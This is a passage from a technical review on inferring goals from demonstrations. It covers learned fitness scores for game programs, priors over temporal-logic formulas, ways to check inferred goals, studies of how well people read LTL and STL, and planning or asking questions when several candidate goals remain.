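They therefore learned a fitness score, f(g) = θ · φ(g), where φ(g) is a vector of 89 features of the program g, each between 0 and 1, and θ is the vector of their weights. Some features measure the program's size or check for redundant conditions. Others measure how well its sections fit together, or whether anyone in the recorded traces had done what it specifies.

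To learn the weights, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each game by deleting a random part of the program and regrowing it from the grammar. For a human game g⁺ and a set of damaged games g₁ to g_K, training minimises

−ln [exp f(g⁺) / (exp f(g⁺) + Σ exp f(g_k))]

which is small when the human game scores well above the damaged ones.

An evolutionary algorithm then searched for new programs with high scores. To keep them varied, it sorted programs into 2,000 cells by features such as the number of throwing or stacking preferences, and kept the highest-scoring program in each cell. The search started from random programs from the grammar rather than human games. Half of the final 2,000 programs scored above the median human game.

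GPT-4 translated all the game programs into English, and 100 new participants rated the games without knowing which were human and which were generated. Generated games from cells that also contained a human game did not differ significantly from human games on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like they seemed. Generated games from other cells seemed less human-like, harder to understand and less fun to play, even though the analysis left out the ten with the lowest fitness. Human games occupy only 47 of the 2,000 cells, so the finding of no significant difference applies to a small part of the space.

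Games with higher fitness scores tended to be rated as more fun and human-like but less creative. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the score favours typical games. An observer using it to infer goals might therefore underrate an unusual goal that someone really has.

### From a fitness score to a prior

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* models how people make goals. It does not infer goals from behaviour. Davidson and colleagues mention using their programs as a prior for goal inference, but only as future work.

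The fitness score cannot serve as a prior by itself. The obvious conversion makes P(g) proportional to exp f(g). But every feature lies between 0 and 1, so f(g) can never fall below some fixed number, and exp f(g) can never fall below some positive one. With infinitely many programs, the total is infinite. One solution is to multiply by the grammar's own probability:

P(g) ∝ P_grammar(g) × exp f(g)

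If the grammar's probabilities sum to one, this total is finite. The grammar then limits the weight of very long programs, and the fitness score favours programs whose parts belong together. The balance between the two would still need testing, because the training compared human games with damaged copies of them, not with random programs from the grammar. The final collection of 2,000 programs cannot replace this calculation, because it keeps one program per cell no matter how common that kind of game is.

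The prior also depends on where the goals came from. Participants had to invent a playful game that they could score, in a room full of toys. A prior fitted to these games would suit an observer watching someone play in that room, but it would probably make throwing too likely for someone in a kitchen.

### Whether people think in formulas

None of these fits shows that people have formulas in their heads. The "not both" grammar explains 84 per cent of the variance in answers about "wudsy", only four percentage points less than the best grammar, although few would say that people reason that way. In the classic category experiment, a rival model that builds rules by simple heuristics did as well as Goodman and colleagues' Bayesian model, though with more fitted parameters. Velez-Ginorio compares studying people only through their behaviour to finding a laptop in nature and trying to understand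 it without looking inside.

An observer who only wants to infer goals can argue that the mechanism doesn't matter. The only thing Bayes' rule uses from a grammar is the total probability it gives each concept, so two grammars that match on these probabilities lead to the same conclusions from the same behaviour and likelihood.

The reply is sound for goals like those in the data. Piantadosi and colleagues tested their fitted grammars only on new examples of the same meanings. Davidson and colleagues went further by withholding 20 games while learning the fitness score, and got results comparable to those from the full set. But the withheld games came from the same bedroom as the rest.

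Grammars that give short goals similar probabilities can give longer goals very different ones, because an extra operator, like "before", saves symbols every time a goal uses it. If each symbol makes a goal ten times less probable, a goal with three "one or the other, but not both" conditions is 10¹⁵ times more probable when the grammar includes "if and only if". The best grammar did not fit the answers about "wudsy" significantly better than the one with only "and", "or" and "not", so those answers are little help to an observer choosing between these two priors.

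## Checking an inferred goal and acting on it

An observer can find out whether the choice of prior matters for a particular goal even when the evidence cannot settle which prior is right. Inference returns a list of formulas with probabilities, and taking the most probable one is risky. The following four checks test for different faults and are best done in order.

| Check | Fault it can reveal |
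|---|---|
| List the most probable formulas and merge those with the same meaning | A goal looks weak because several spellings share its probability |
| Repeat the inference with another reasonable prior | The prior chose the goal |
| Find a trace on which the leading formulas disagree | The demonstrations never tested the difference |
| Test on new demonstrations and in a changed environment | The formula fits accidents of the sample or the setting |

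### Merging equivalent formulas

Suppose a search of gridworld goals returns this list, with invented probabilities:

- F yellow: 30 per cent
- F yellow ∧ G ¬red: 25 per cent
- G ¬red ∧ F yellow: 20 per cent
- F yellow ∧ ¬F red: 15 per cent
- various others: 10 per cent

The most probable formula allows the robot to cross lava, but the next three all mean "recharge and never touch red", and together they have 60 per cent of the probability.

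To test whether two formulas are equivalent, a program searches for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. If it proves that no such trace exists, the formulas express the same concept. For goals written as Python programs, the observer can only compare outputs on many scenes. Adding the probabilities of equivalent formulas is correct when the prior is over formulas. If the prior is over concepts, each concept should count once, no matter how many equivalent formulas the search found.

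The observer should merge only formulas that agree on every trace, including traces that the current map does not allow. Otherwise, on a map without lava, it would merge "recharge" with "recharge and never touch red", even though the two goals differ on maps with lava.

It also helps to add up the probability of every goal that implies a particular rule. The most probable formula may have only a small share of the total, while nearly all the others imply that the robot must avoid lava.

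### Repeating the inference with another prior

A reasonable second prior might use a different penalty for length, replace "until" with "before", or be a flatter version of the original. In the three-event example, changing only the prior lowered the probability of "no constraint" from 21 to 1 per cent.

The most useful thing to report is the length penalty at which the inferred goal changes, because readers can then judge whether a sensible penalty is above or below it. In the gridworld, the full task has 13 more symbols than "recharge", and its log likelihood is 22 nats higher. The two goals therefore tie when each extra symbol makes a formula about 5.4 times less probable, or 7.7 times after counting the 96 equally long ways to write the full task. The observer infers the full task if the penalty is smaller than this and "recharge" if it is larger.

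Changing the prior can coincide with a change in the inferred formula without causing it. The extra rule "fork before spoon" appeared under only one of Shah and colleagues' priors, but the arithmetic suggested that the search or the software was responsible. Scoring both winning formulas under both priors shows whether the prior explains the difference.

### Finding a trace that separates two goals

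*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* uses a small table-setting example with two candidate goals:

- Loose: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl. Never put out the fork, and eventually put out the bowl.
- Strict: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate). The same, but the plate must come before the bowl.

If every demonstration puts out the plate and then the bowl, the strict and loose formulas both accept all of them. To find a trace on which the formulas differ, a program builds an automaton for "loose and not strict" and searches for the shortest trace it accepts, which is putting out the bowl alone. The opposite search, for "strict and not loose", finds nothing because every trace that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the loose one.

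The observer can now ask the teacher whether the bowl alone would be acceptable. If the teacher says no, however, the strict goal is not the only explanation. The teacher may want both pieces on the table and not care about their order. A second trace separates that goal from the strict one:

| Trace | Loose | Both pieces, any order | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | accepts | accepts | accepts |
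| Bowl only | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Bowl, then plate | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Comparing several leading goals before choosing a question is therefore worthwhile. However, a trace that separates these goals will not reveal a mistake they all share.

### New demonstrations and a changed environment

The observer can test an inferred formula by setting aside some demonstrations before the inference and then checking whether the formula accepts them. This can expose a formula that is too strict, but a short test often misses the error. For example, if the formula wrongly requires a habit that the demonstrator follows 95 per cent of the time, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten held-out demonstrations will all follow it.

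An observer cannot tell that an inferred goal is too loose by checking whether it accepts successful demonstrations, because even the formula "true" accepts them all. To detect a loose goal, the observer needs labelled failures, or a likelihood that measures how well each goal predicts the new behaviour.

When a few people provide all the demonstrations, as in the table-setting task, a random split puts each person's habits in both the training and test sets. Holding out all of one person's demonstrations is a harder and better test.

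Testing an inferred goal in a changed environment can reveal faults that more data from the same setting would not. For example, the robot with a learned reward walked through lava after someone removed a charger. The observer can move objects, block the usual route or put a red tile on the shortest path, then run a planner with the inferred goal. Someone still has to judge the result or demonstrate the task in the new setting, because the planner shows only what the inferred goal implies.

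### Goals that the same data cannot separate

On a map without red tiles, the goals "recharge" and "recharge and never touch red" predict the same behaviour, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds.

No check on the same data removes this limit. A second prior may reverse the ranking without showing which ranking is right. A search for a trace that distinguishes the two goals will find one, but that trace contains a red tile, so nobody can produce it on this map. Both goals score the same on held-out demonstrations from the map. The observer needs a different map, an answer from the teacher, or outside knowledge, such as the fact that lava destroys robots.

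Physical constraints have the same effect. People have to place stacked plates and bowls from the bottom up whether or not they care about the order. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) describes a milder case, in which a teacher always puts out the dishes before the cutlery. The teacher may be following a social convention, or the order may be a coincidence. More varied demonstrations could show which it is, because the teacher is able to put out the cutlery first.

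An observer can find untested rules by calculating each rule's random satisfaction rate in the demonstrated settings. If the rate is 1, the demonstrations contain no evidence for the rule, and the observer should say so next to the formula. The observer should label rules it assumed in the same way. For example, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues supplied the rules about lava and recharging in one test of Demonstration Informed Specification Search, so that test measured only the program's ability to find the drying rule.

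### Comparing clauses or comparing behaviour

When researchers know the true goal, they need a score for how close the inferred goal is to it. Shah and colleagues use the share of distinct clauses that the two formulas have in common, which is easy to calculate but treats every clause as equally important.

In the table-setting task, three of the true formula's twelve clauses fix the order of the two plates and the bowl. When all eight pieces are placed, 6,720 of the 40,320 possible orders are acceptable. The table compares four wrong formulas with the true one.

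| Error in the inferred formula | Clause overlap | Permitted orders that are acceptable | Acceptable orders that it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits "large plate before bowl" | 0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| Omits "small plate before bowl" | 0.92 | 50% | 100% |
| Adds "knife before mug" | 0.92 | 100% | 50% |
| Omits all three ordering rules | 0.75 | 17% | 100% |

The three errors have the same overlap but different effects. The first is harmless because the other two rules already imply the missing one. With the second, a robot that chooses at random among the permitted orders would make a mistake half the time. With the third, a robot would never make a mistake, but a judge would reject half of all good work.

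The two columns on the right compare behaviour. They need to be separate because a single figure for agreement on random traces can be as misleading as clause overlap. A formula that rejects every order agrees with the true formula on 83 per cent of the 40,320 orders, because most orders are wrong. The formula that omits "small plate before bowl" also agrees on 83 per cent.

### Whether people can read the formulas

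Researchers often recommend temporal logic because people can inspect the resulting formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of interpretability, but none had tested it on people other than their authors.

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, most of them new to formal logic. Each person saw 30 game positions from a simple version of capture the flag, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet it" or "invalid because some permitted plan loses". On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time (standard deviation 20 percentage points).

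People tended to approve specifications, which is more worrying than their average accuracy. They approved specifications more often than they rejected them, even when the specifications permitted a loss. Wrongly approving a specification is the mistake that matters most for an inferred goal, since a formula without a lava rule looks fine to anyone who checks only that the rules it contains are sensible. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

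In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy by having some participants draw example paths before answering. Participants now chose between "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would give 50 per cent. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent. Those who drew paths scored 66 or 67 per cent, depending on whether they received feedback, and those who did not draw scored 62 per cent. The difference was not significant, and drawing roughly doubled the time taken. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the drawn paths broke the specification.

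These tasks were demanding because people had to think about every plan that a specification permits. Reading a short formula is easier. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) asked students and researchers to translate between LTL and English. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) later tested other groups, including people at a symposium on finite-trace logic. The table shows how often answers were wrong.

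| Group | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students on a later run of the course | 24% | 47% |
| 31 students who had only read a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| 24 respondents from the symposium | 20% | 34% |

Several common misreadings of formulas would distort an inferred goal. Half of the 57 students showed signs of reading "x U y" as if y never has to happen. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another misreading, in which x must become false at the moment y becomes true. The ordering rule ¬b U a would then require b to happen at the same moment as a. People also added or ignored "always" (G). Fahim and colleagues' program returned ¬x for the goal "x never happens", and a reader who supplied the missing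 G would have approved a formula that covers only the first step.

Together these studies support only a weaker claim, that formulas have exact meanings and trained people can read short ones fairly well. People are poor at noticing what a formula fails to forbid, and a computer is better suited to finding such cases. The symposium respondents got only 8 per cent of questions wrong when deciding whether a given trace satisfied a formula, whereas guessing would get half wrong. This suggests showing behaviour to the teacher, especially traces that satisfy some of the leading goals but not others, and asking whether it is acceptable.

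Siu and colleagues likewise recommend showing example executions and letting people choose among several specifications instead of approving one. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could generate edge cases, such as paths that barely satisfy the specification. Neither study tested its proposals. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) gives some practical support for showing examples. The researchers used a tool that generates an example signal for a formula, and found it helpful even though they already knew logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers timeline drawings and short explanations that link each part of a requirement to part of the formula. Explaining the clauses in a formula may still do little to reveal that one is missing.

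### Acting when several goals remain

A robot may have to act before the correct goal is known. Shah, Li and Shah's method, Planning with Uncertain Specifications, gives the planner every candidate formula and its probability. The designer chooses one of four criteria for scoring a trace. Each formula φ contributes s(φ), which is 1 if the trace satisfies φ and −1 if it does not.

- **Most likely:** use s(φ) for the most probable formula and ignore the rest.
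- **Maximum coverage:** add up s(φ) over all the formulas, so that each has an equal vote.
- **Minimum regret:** add up P(φ) s(φ), so that probable formulas count for more. The score equals twice the probability that the trace is acceptable, minus one.
- **Chance constraint:** keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drop the others, and add up P(φ) s(φ) for those that remain.

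Take the loose and strict table-setting goals again, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Criterion | Plate, then bowl | Bowl only | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Maximum coverage | 2 | 0 | Plate, then bowl |
| Minimum regret | 1 | 0.4 | Plate, then bowl |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | Plate, then bowl |

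Putting out the plate first satisfies both goals, so a cautious robot does that. A robot that considers only the most likely goal has no reason to put out the plate, despite a 30 per cent chance that the teacher wants it.

Coverage and regret can disagree when no trace satisfies every goal. In one of the paper's examples, two compatible goals have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, which conflicts with both, has 0.8. Satisfying the first two scores 1 for coverage and −0.6 for regret, while satisfying the third scores −1 and 0.6. Coverage therefore favors the two improbable goals, which makes sense if each formula comes from a different expert whose wishes count equally, but makes little sense for inferred goals, where regret is the natural choice. Coverage also counts the same goal again for each equivalent formula, which is another reason to merge such formulas first.

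To plan with a list of goals, the method combines their automata into one reward machine. In the worst case, the machine's size grows exponentially with the number of formulas, but related formulas share much of their structure. In the two-goal example, the machine can reach only five of the twelve possible combined states.

Shah, Li and Shah tested the criteria on a table-setting posterior inferred from 30 demonstrations, choosing the one with the most uncertainty. It contained 25 formulas, with the true one ranked fourth. The average clause overlap with the true formula was 85 per cent. They ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation.

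| Criterion | Formulas used | States in the reward machine | Runs that broke a rule | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, and about half the runs of the policy based on it went wrong, as expected from comparing the permitted orders. On a real robot arm, that policy broke a rule in 8 of 20 runs, while the other policies broke none. Keeping only three formulas prevented nearly all the errors, even though the true formula was not among them, presumably because the three together covered the rules that mattered.

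Caution made the robot less flexible. The minimum-regret policy used fewer than a third of the 6,720 acceptable orders. That loss is minor when laying a table, but it could matter if an unnecessary rule made the task slow or impossible.

All four criteria weight every failure equally, which can be dangerous. Suppose "recharge" has a probability of 0.9 and "recharge and never touch red" has 0.1. A route through red lava always reaches the charger, while a safe detour reaches it 85 per cent of the time. Minimum regret gives the lava route 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the detour 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, so the robot crosses the lava. If the designer weighted touching red ten times as heavily as other failures, the lava route would score −0.1 and the robot would take the detour.

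### Asking the teacher

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* uses the same list of goals to choose questions. The robot calculates the probability that the teacher would accept each possible execution, then performs the one closest to 50 per cent. With the loose and strict goals, "plate, then bowl" is certain to be acceptable and anything with the fork is certain not to be, so the robot puts out only the bowl, which has a 70 per cent chance of being acceptable. The teacher watches and answers "acceptable" or "unacceptable", without having to read a formula, and the robot updates its probabilities. In simulations with one to six questions, this method brought the robot's beliefs closer to the true goal than either the same number of extra demonstrations or questions about random executions. The method assumes that the teacher always answers correctly. It is also limited to what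 the robot can perform in front of the teacher, so on a map without red tiles, no execution can reveal whether the teacher would mind the robot crossing lava.
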